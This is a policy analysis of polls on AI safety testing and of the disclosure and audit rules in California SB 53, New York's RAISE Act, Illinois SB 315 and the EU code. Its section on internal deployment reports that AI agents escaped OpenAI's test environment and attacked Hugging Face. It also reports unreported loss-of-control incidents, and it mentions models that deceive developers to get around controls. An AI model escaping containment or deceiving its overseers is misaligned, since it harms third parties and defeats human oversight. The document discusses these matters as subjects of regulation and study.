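In surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing on a policy, then arguments for and against it, before saying whether they favour it. For its 2025 survey on AI, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material to check that it was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available. This gave the survey the same protection against slanted wording as the California poll that the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball, but the Maryland respondents learned much more before they answered.

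Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels completed the full questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took about 20 minutes. They first read about the benefits of AI, including new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and about its risks. They then read that a government can either act after a product has done harm or try to prevent the harm, as it does when it requires tests of new drugs.

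The main proposal covered AI programs that make decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as who gets a loan, a job, a government benefit or payment for medical treatment. Each new program would have to pass tests to be approved for general use. The government, or an independent third party it had verified, would test whether the program followed regulations and best practices, protected private data, resisted hacking and avoided unintended bias.

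Respondents then judged ten arguments, alternately for and against, and the last one they read before voting was against.

| Argument | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% | 39% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | 84% | 40% |
| A state fraud detector wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% | 47% |
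| Health insurers used AI to reject as many claims as possible | 82% | 45% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | 33% |
| **Against testing** | | |
| Caution costs money, hurts innovation and loses benefits | 60% | 20% |
| The private sector can deal with risks faster than government | 64% | 22% |
| Companies are already liable for harm under existing law | 62% | 20% |
| Companies that harm their customers lose them | 59% | 19% |
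| Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 25% |

Majorities found every objection convincing, so respondents heard a credible case against testing. Many people must have agreed with both sides, since 83% accepted the argument about prevention and 60% accepted the reply about cost and innovation, an overlap of at least 43%. The difference is clearer in the last column, where the arguments for testing did about twice as well as the objections. The most effective objection, that federal officials might use the tests to impose liberal or conservative values, persuaded 69% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans.

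After all this, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents, who had also heard least about AI beforehand. Some of this support was weak. Respondents had also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. So at least nine points of the 79% came from people who found it no better than tolerable.

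Two related proposals had nearly as much support. Support was 78% for letting the government audit programs already in use, or hire outsiders to do so, and 74% for making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program. Most people supported the second proposal even though 59% were persuaded by the warning that a leak could expose intellectual property and 66% by the argument that the government should have to go to a judge first. Because that proposal covers disclosure of training data to the government, the result is weak evidence of support for publishing safety-test results.

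The survey cannot measure how much the arguments changed respondents' minds, because respondents did not vote before reading them and no randomly chosen group voted without them. The ten-point gap between this 79% and Verasight's 89% for outside review does not show whether the arguments reduced support, since the proposals differed. The survey does show that a large majority still wanted mandatory testing after reading strong arguments against it. Support was also stable over time. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in March 2024 support was 81% for testing, 77% for audits and 72% for disclosure, all within two points of the later figures.

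None of the five arguments against testing mentions China or any other country, although the White House had just published a plan that opposed AI regulation because it might stop the United States from dominating the field. That omission might matter more for the most powerful models than for software that screens job applicants.

The 79% cannot be used as a measure of support for testing frontier models, because the proposals covered AI that makes decisions about people. Someone checking a loan program looks for bias and broken rules in a single task, while someone checking a frontier model may want to know whether it can help build a biological weapon, and publishing the answer could itself be dangerous. People who remember a wrongful fraud accusation have a concrete reason to want the first kind of test, and they may want the second as well.

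The AI Policy Institute had found much weaker support for oversight among young adults, but in the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 84% of people under 35 favoured testing, compared with 80% of those aged 65 and over. Unlike the institute, the program removed people who failed its attention checks, which is consistent with the suspicion that careless answers had depressed the institute's figures for the young. But in the Fox News poll of May 2026, only 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the oldest group. Careless answers are unlikely to explain that gap, because live interviewers questioned most of the sample by telephone. Young people may value innovation more while still wanting a test for software that could turn them down for a job.

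The program repeated its main questions in a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) found that 78% favoured a government test before use, 74% favoured audits and 80% favoured a new federal agency to oversee AI. In May and June, the program surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Support ranged from 71% to 85% for the test and from 58% to 77% for audits. The district figures are rough, since some samples had little more than 400 people. The item most relevant to frontier models was an international treaty to regulate "large-scale AI programs", which 77% favoured nationally, although a treaty is very different from a testing law.

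### Choosing between whole proposals

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each person two complete proposals with randomly assigned features and ask them to choose one. From many such choices, they work out how much each feature matters. Because respondents must weigh several features together, it is harder to give the answer that merely sounds right than when they are asked directly whether they value safety more than innovation.

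In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment of this kind, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation, and it would apply either nationally or internationally, giving eight possible proposals. For example, one pair might compare national safety rules developed by a government with international rules developed by technology firms to promote innovation.

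Respondents compared nine pairs of options, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the option they preferred, then rated both from 1 to 7. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

The analysis compares how often people chose proposals that promised safety with how often they chose proposals that promised innovation, whatever else the proposals contained. The other parts were assigned at random, so they are about the same on average in both groups, and the difference between the two percentages must come from the purpose. If people did not care about the purpose, both percentages would be 50%.

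Lundgren and Tallberg found that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. People also preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but each of those gaps was roughly a quarter as large.

The 12-point difference and Quinnipiac's 86% to 9% measure different things, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean weaker support. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. These figures imply that the safety proposal won about 60% of the time when the purposes differed. Because this is a share of choices, not people, it could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards safety, or that some people always choose it while others decide on different grounds.

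Some choices were also fairly arbitrary. Respondents picked the proposal on the left 56% of the time, regardless of its content, and 39% failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem created the preference for safety, because the purposes appeared on the left or right at random, and the results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. Inattention probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

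Respondents in all seven countries favoured safety over innovation, though not always by a clear margin. They clearly favoured government over technology firms in only four.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, among the strongest | Government | International |
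| United States | 5.40 | Safety, among the strongest | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, among the strongest | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modest | No clear preference | International |

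Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg offer reasonable explanations for the differences between countries, though the experiment did not test them. They suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth from technology, and that people in Brazil and South Africa may be more open to rules from companies because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology.

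The Indian and South African results also depend heavily on a few people, because the panels contained few respondents with little education and the weighting compensated by counting some individuals as 16 or 17 people. The British sample had the same problem. Without weights, the preferences were in the same direction and about as strong or stronger, so the heavy weighting adds uncertainty but doesn't explain the main result.

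Highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than people with none of those advantages, by about eight points, and a stronger preference for government over technology firms, by about nine. Policymakers tend to come from this group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety. The Maryland survey fits the finding about government, since 93% of people with a postgraduate degree supported a government-approved test there, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

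The experiment ranks the parts of a proposal well, but it does not show how many people would support a given law. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so most respondents were choosing between things they could accept. A preference for rules from "government authorities" concerns who writes the rules, so it does not show that respondents want independent reviewers to check the product. In the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms.

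People can choose a government over technology firms without having much faith in that government. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

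### When innovation means medicine

A survey by Ipsos and Google seems to contradict the preference for safety. The pollsters asked people in 19 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields and "protecting industries through regulation". According to Stanford HAI, 58% chose science and medicine and 41% chose regulation. Majorities of 52% to 67% chose science and medicine in Britain and the six other European countries surveyed (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain). Yet British and German respondents had shown some of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

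The wording can explain much of this. The Ipsos and Google question linked innovation to curing diseases, its most attractive purpose, and regulation to protecting industries, which few people would rank higher. Lundgren and Tallberg contrasted "technological innovation in AI" with the safety of people. Google also sells AI and has an interest in the answer. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the American polls, where the downside was described abstractly as "slower AI development". Europeans who want safety rules might be less willing to accept a delay if they thought it would hold up a new medicine.

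## What disclosing safety-test results can mean

Verasight's respondents supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing". A lawmaker writing that into law has to decide what the companies must release, to whom and when, and what they may withhold.

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus by giving the model and some biologists the same 200 laboratory questions. It could release a one-line summary that the model is below the company's danger threshold. It could release the scores, say 62% for the model and 70% for the biologists. It could add the methods, such as how many attempts the model had at each question and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. Or it could release the raw records, with every question and answer. The more the company releases, the more outsiders can check, but the more sensitive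 information it reveals. Readers of the summary have to trust the company. With the raw records, another biologist could mark the answers again, but anyone could also read the model's 124 correct answers about growing viruses.

A company could disclose its safety-test results to the public, to a government office or only to chosen evaluators. Publishing them a month before release, rather than on release day, would give people time to object before the product goes on sale. Regular reports, every three months for example, could also cover models that the company has not released.

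The 89% who supported disclosure in Verasight's survey did not necessarily support the same law. Some might have pictured a star rating like the ones for car safety, or a full technical record, while others might have been thinking of tests of what chatbots say to teenagers. The survey didn't measure how many of them would back each version. The question did include the word "publicly", so a law that let only officials see the results would offer less than respondents were asked about.

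### The rules in three states and the EU

Three US states have passed nearly identical disclosure laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

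| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results, by release day | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
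| For officials only | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework; a report on each model before release; incident reports |
| What companies may redact | Trade secrets; anything that endangers cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law protects | Same as California | Same as California | Nothing in the framework that goes to officials |
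| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

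The state laws put most of their duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. The laws therefore don't require a company to disclose the results of tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

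The public gets something close to the one-line summary in the virus example. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments that its own safety framework called for, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It may do this in its system card. The California and Illinois laws encourage companies to disclose more, but none of the three laws requires them to publish scores, methods or records. Developers can wait until release day to publish the summaries, so outsiders may get no time to object before the release.

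The company also decides what to redact. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. None of the three laws requires it to give the state that version. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will see it, but state officials have no explicit right to an unredacted copy of the auditor's report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). An attorney general who suspects a company of hiding something can still demand documents in an investigation, as California's did when he subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026.

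The duty to report incidents is narrow. In California, New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) is a "critical safety incident" only if someone is killed or hurt as a result, even if the thief is a foreign government. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The public sees only anonymised totals in a yearly state report, first due in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois.

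The fines are small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe one. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with details such as a model's release date and intended uses, but they face no fine under these provisions.

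Signing the European code is one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, their complete safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have built so far. Before putting a model on the market, they also send the AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and reduced its risks, according to the law firm BCLP.

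Under the code, companies publish information only in summarised form, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. EU officials therefore learn much more about a model than Californian officials do, but the European public has a weaker right to information than the Californian public. Verasight's respondents might well have disagreed about which arrangement is better. The EU's enforcement powers are also much stronger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order a recall, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The fines in the table come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

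### When the Illinois duties begin

Law firms have described the Illinois law's start dates differently. DLA Piper mentions a later start only for the audits. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to give 2028 as the start date for the transparency and incident reports as well as the framework, though the firm's own summary does not. Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit requirements start in 2028 and most of the others in 2027.

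The statute's text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. Its last section puts the whole act into force on 1 January 2027. The subsections on the framework and on audits each set a later date, 1 January 2028, but the subsection on transparency reports does not. A company that releases a frontier model in the spring of 2027 will therefore have to produce a transparency report under the Illinois act.

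That leaves an odd gap, because the report has to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require for another year. The gap should hardly matter in practice, because California already requires a framework from the same companies, and New York will from the day the Illinois act takes effect. Companies also seem to treat the three laws as one standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day it passed the state's House, published a framework designed to match all three laws, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports.

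### What developers publish now

The leading developers already publish much more than the state laws require. A summary of a model's risk assessments might need only a few pages, but Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300. Both the system card and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra include unflattering findings.

Developers disclose less about outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that reporting varies in style and substance even within one company. They add that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting on outside assessments has declined over time. Evaluators, including METR and the security firm Irregular, have sometimes published details themselves. SB 53 now requires a summary of the "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved",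 but a sentence or two might satisfy that requirement.

Long system cards are therefore partly a choice, and companies could legally make them much shorter. Disclosures under another Californian law, AB 2013, suggest what shorter cards might look like. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined what companies posted when it came into effect. A reader would have learned very little from OpenAI's short document, which listed publicly available information, data from partners and material from users among its data sources, or from Google's similarly brief statement, which covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

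Disclosure may work better for safety tests than for training data, because a thorough system card improves a company's reputation, while a detailed list of training data could mostly bring it copyright lawsuits. But that benefit depends on readers who care, and it will be weakest for a company with bad results. The two cards also come from two of the leading companies, so they are poor evidence of what the others do. When California passed SB 53, its legislature found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

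### The first year of SB 53

Evidence on compliance with SB 53 is thin so far, and much of it consists of accusations. The law lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group says it has found a consistent pattern in which companies seem to set aside such commitments when they conflict with releasing a model.

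According to Fortune (2026), the group said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

A campaign group's allegation proves nothing by itself, but this one points to a weakness in the law. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework. A case of this kind would therefore depend on what the framework meant. The company writes the framework, and a vague one is harder to break than a precise one. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each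 topic, while the California and Illinois versions don't include the words "in detail".

### When the result is itself dangerous

The usual objection to publishing safety tests is that some results would help people who want to cause harm. If the virus test showed that a model was better than trained biologists, the questions and answers could serve as a manual. The methods might also help an attacker if they revealed which prompts got past the model's safeguards. But people can learn that a model is dangerous without seeing this material, and that conclusion is what most of the public would want to hear.

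The state laws require a company to summarise the result but let it redact whatever it needs to for public safety or national security. Anthropic says in its card that it treats its model as able to help with known biological weapons, which shows that a company can publish its conclusion without the dangerous details. It is less clear how much a company may hide on these grounds. A company could in principle redact the conclusion too, arguing that publishing it would attract terrorists to the model. The company would have to disclose that it had removed something, but the public could not judge whether the reason was good.

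The common answer to this objection is tiered disclosure. Everyone would learn the conclusion, roughly how serious it is and what the company did about it. A government office or vetted experts would also see the questions, scores and answers, and could say whether the public version was fair. The EU code comes fairly close, because its signatories report to the AI Office before release and EU law requires the office to protect confidential information. The American states have only the public tier, because their officials receive no fuller version of the transparency report.

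Tiered disclosure also has drawbacks. An office that holds detailed test results from every leading company is an attractive target for spies. The public would have to trust the office, and Stanford HAI reported that fewer than a third of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Tiered disclosure is still better than relying on the company alone. Someone outside the company would know when a redaction went too far, and an official has less to gain from hiding a bad result than the company that sells the model.

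### A model that never leaves the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps its most powerful model for its own staff does not have to publish a transparency report on it. The company's public framework describes how it plans to manage the risks of internal use, but its findings go to California's Office of Emergency Services in a summary every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. People cannot obtain these summaries through a public records request because the legislature was concerned that they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

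The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an AI model can cause harm even when nobody outside the company that developed it can use it. The agents that carried out the attack ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. California sued the company on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

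According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. In late August, OpenAI did publish a report on the July attack, saying it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

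SB 53 would probably not have revealed most of those incidents. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the harm that Hugging Face described, access to five customer datasets, falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law has one category that requires no harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack fits this category. That may be one reason the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum penalty, though penalties for many violations could add up.

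*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report, including to the public, on the models they use internally. A company could save work by basing the public version on the confidential summaries it already has to write, with sensitive details redacted. According to the paper, the extra cost of each report should be fairly low after the initial set-up, although it did not analyse the costs. The paper acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to do so is weak because regulators can later use published frameworks and reports as evidence against a dishonest company. California's allegation about the 80 incidents, if true, is a reason to doubt this, because OpenAI also had a published framework and the larger number came out only when investigators asked.

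Trade secrets are a stronger objection to disclosing test results for internal models than for released ones. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test its abilities themselves, so they learn little from a report of its scores. They could learn from a report on an internal model what a company has achieved, and perhaps how, months before the model is released. AI companies have already objected to disclosure on such grounds. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* quotes the complaint that disclosure under the law on training data offers a "roadmap to learn how companies like xAI are developing and training" their models.

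A company can say that an internal model has crossed a danger threshold without explaining how it trained the model. It could also give officials the information at once and publish it later, when it has lost most of its commercial value. A delay would be less acceptable if the company had lost control of a model in a way that put outsiders at risk. Hugging Face, for instance, would have benefited from a warning that agents were escaping from OpenAI's tests.

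### Many tests, few of them reported

A company can mislead people with results that are all true. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to fail a safety test four times out of five. If the company runs the test once, the model will probably fail. If it runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the runs are independent, and after ten runs it is 89%. A company that reported only its best run would usually have a reassuring result to publish. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because staff may look for a fault in the test and rerun it after a bad result but not after a good one.

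The temptation arises because developers test so often. Signatories to the EU code run light, often automated tests throughout a model's development, at points they define by time or by the amount of computation used. They also carry out a full risk assessment before release. They may have hundreds of results for a single danger, because they test different versions of the model and question it in different ways.

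SB 53 deals with this only in part. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, so leaving one out would break the law. It can leave out tests done outside the framework, and the law does not specify whether ten runs of a test count as one assessment or ten. The ban on misleading statements could apply to a flagrant case if anyone found out. An employee might reveal it, and California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, but New York's law has no such protection.

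A more direct remedy would be to require companies to list every test run, including the ones that went badly. The same problem arose with drug trials, and many countries now require companies to register trials publicly so that they can't hide them. For AI, a complete list could be so long that the important results would be hard to find. It would probably be enough for companies to state, for each danger, which tests they ran, on which versions of the model, how many times, and the worst result. The worst result matters more than the average because someone who wants to misuse a model can also try many times.

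Companies might respond to such a rule by testing less. If every bad result becomes public, a manager has a reason not to look for one, and a lawyer might well advise against it. The state laws add to this incentive because they do not prescribe any particular test, so a company with a thinner framework has fewer assessments to summarise. But this objection rests on reasoning about incentives, and SB 53 is less than a year old, so there is little experience to check it against.

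The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. The EU code does this to some extent, since its signatories must examine certain risks for every model it covers and complete a full assessment before release. The state laws offer a weaker safeguard by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework, such as dropping an important test, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics would then at least know what had been removed and could question the decision.

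### Reports that few people can read

Even complete and honest reports may be of little use to most of the people who support disclosure in surveys. Few will read 300 pages on a model, and those who do will find scores on tests they have never heard of. A reassuring summary could leave them worse informed if they take it as proof that someone has checked.

Most people do not need to read the reports themselves, as long as others do. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, for instance, and anyone could understand the verdict. Journalists and rival companies also have reasons to look for weak points. Even experts cannot find them in a one-line summary, which is an argument for publishing scores and methods where doing so is not dangerous.

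Disclosure would also be more useful if readers could compare companies. SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law prescribes no common tests, units or format. One company may report the share of questions its model got right, while another may say only that its model stayed below a threshold the company set itself. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This makes them easier to collect but doesn't make them comparable, because their contents can still be vague. New York may be able to require a common format for test results without a new law, because the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting and publication requirements.

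## What independent review can mean

A company writes its own safety reports, however much it has to disclose. Independent review brings in an outsider to test the model or check what the company did. Verasight's respondents supported review by "independent, third-party evaluators", but the question did not specify who these evaluators would be or what would make them independent.

### Whom the public wants as tester

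In 2025 Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of US adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Respondents could evidently name more than one tester, since the figures total 157%. At least 20% must have named both independent experts and the government.

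Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in AI and other technologies. A group with that aim would not obviously push for stricter safety rules.

The 24-point gap between experts and government may help explain why the AI Policy Institute, which asked only about government review, found less support than Verasight did. The gap is a rough guide, because people who didn't name the government as a tester might still accept it as one. "Independent experts" is also the most flattering of the three labels. Respondents might have been less supportive of experts whom the company chooses and pays, which is what Illinois will require.

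Gallup also asked who should write the rules. The government (54%) and companies working together (53%) had about equal support, and only 16% would let each company write its own. More than twice as many people would let a company test its own product as would let it set its own rules. The state laws do nearly the reverse. Each company writes its own safety framework, and Illinois requires an outsider to check whether the company followed it.

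On a further question, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. The wording probably raised support, because it paired AI safety with data security, a popular cause in its own right, and referred to "maintaining" rules when the United States had hardly any for frontier models. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people had in mind.

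Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 for the next round, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). Trust in AI was still low and had barely changed, so there is no sign that people have become more willing to take the companies' word.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

In a model evaluation, the reviewer tests the model directly. In the virus example, the reviewer would ask the model new laboratory questions and mark the answers. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether the company kept its promises. If the company promised in its safety framework to ask 200 questions before every release, the auditor would look for records showing that staff asked all 200 and that the executive in charge saw the score before approving the release.

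The two kinds of review can give opposite results. A company that promised an easy test and ran it would pass its audit no matter how dangerous its model was, while a company with a harmless model would fail if it skipped a test it had promised.

In a well-known product safety case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the German certification firm it had hired, kept approving its quality system. TÜV's job was to check procedures and records, and the company hid the silicone before inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. Cutting open a few implants bought from a hospital would probably have revealed it much sooner.

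Either kind of review is worth little if the reviewer is not independent, and independence depends on the practical terms of the review. A company that chooses its reviewer can pick a lenient one, and a reviewer who relies on the fee has a reason to keep the client happy. Access matters just as much, because someone who gets two days with the public chatbot will learn less than someone who gets a month with the company's internal records and the model without its safeguards. If a reviewer needs the company's permission to publish, a serious finding may never reach anyone else.

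### The Illinois audit, step by step

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes one later has 90 days to begin. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the company other services could also do the audit.

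The company must then give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use, and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the company told the state about every incident. It may well find out anyway, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company has to follow its framework.

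At the end, the auditor writes a report on whether the company "substantially complied", explaining any material deviation and recommending improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It must describe the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

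Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in its other reports, so it can redact criticism of itself if it can argue that the passage would expose a trade secret or a security weakness. That argument will sometimes be right, but the company will also have a motive to redact more than it needs to, because audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", as the law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*.

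State officials may ask for the report, but the act gives them only the redacted version. Legislators still seem to have expected officials to hold a full copy sometimes, because they exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The company has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so an investigator could at least know that it exists. A company that fails to have the audit done faces the same fines as for other violations of the act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

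This is very different from the review "before deployment" that Verasight asked about. In Illinois the auditor examines the company, and the company doesn't have to wait for the audit before it releases a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in the same year, so a yearly audit could easily come after both. An outsider will test the model itself only if the company arranges it. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the description can be so vague that an auditor could hardly find the company in breach of it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes one such promise: "we may also solicit external expert input".

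The difference is easy to miss. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* begins by saying that companies must prove their most powerful systems safe before releasing them to the public, which the act does not require. It ends more accurately, reporting that advocates want later versions of the law to let outside experts judge whether a model is ready for release.

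PYMNTS also reports that New York requires a single independent audit once a developer is large enough, but this appears to be a mistake. The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Cooley and DLA Piper agree. New York's bill included yearly audits when its sponsors introduced it, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the last amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California also left audits out, although the state's AI policy working group had recommended them.

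### Licensed verifiers, a Virginian study and the European code

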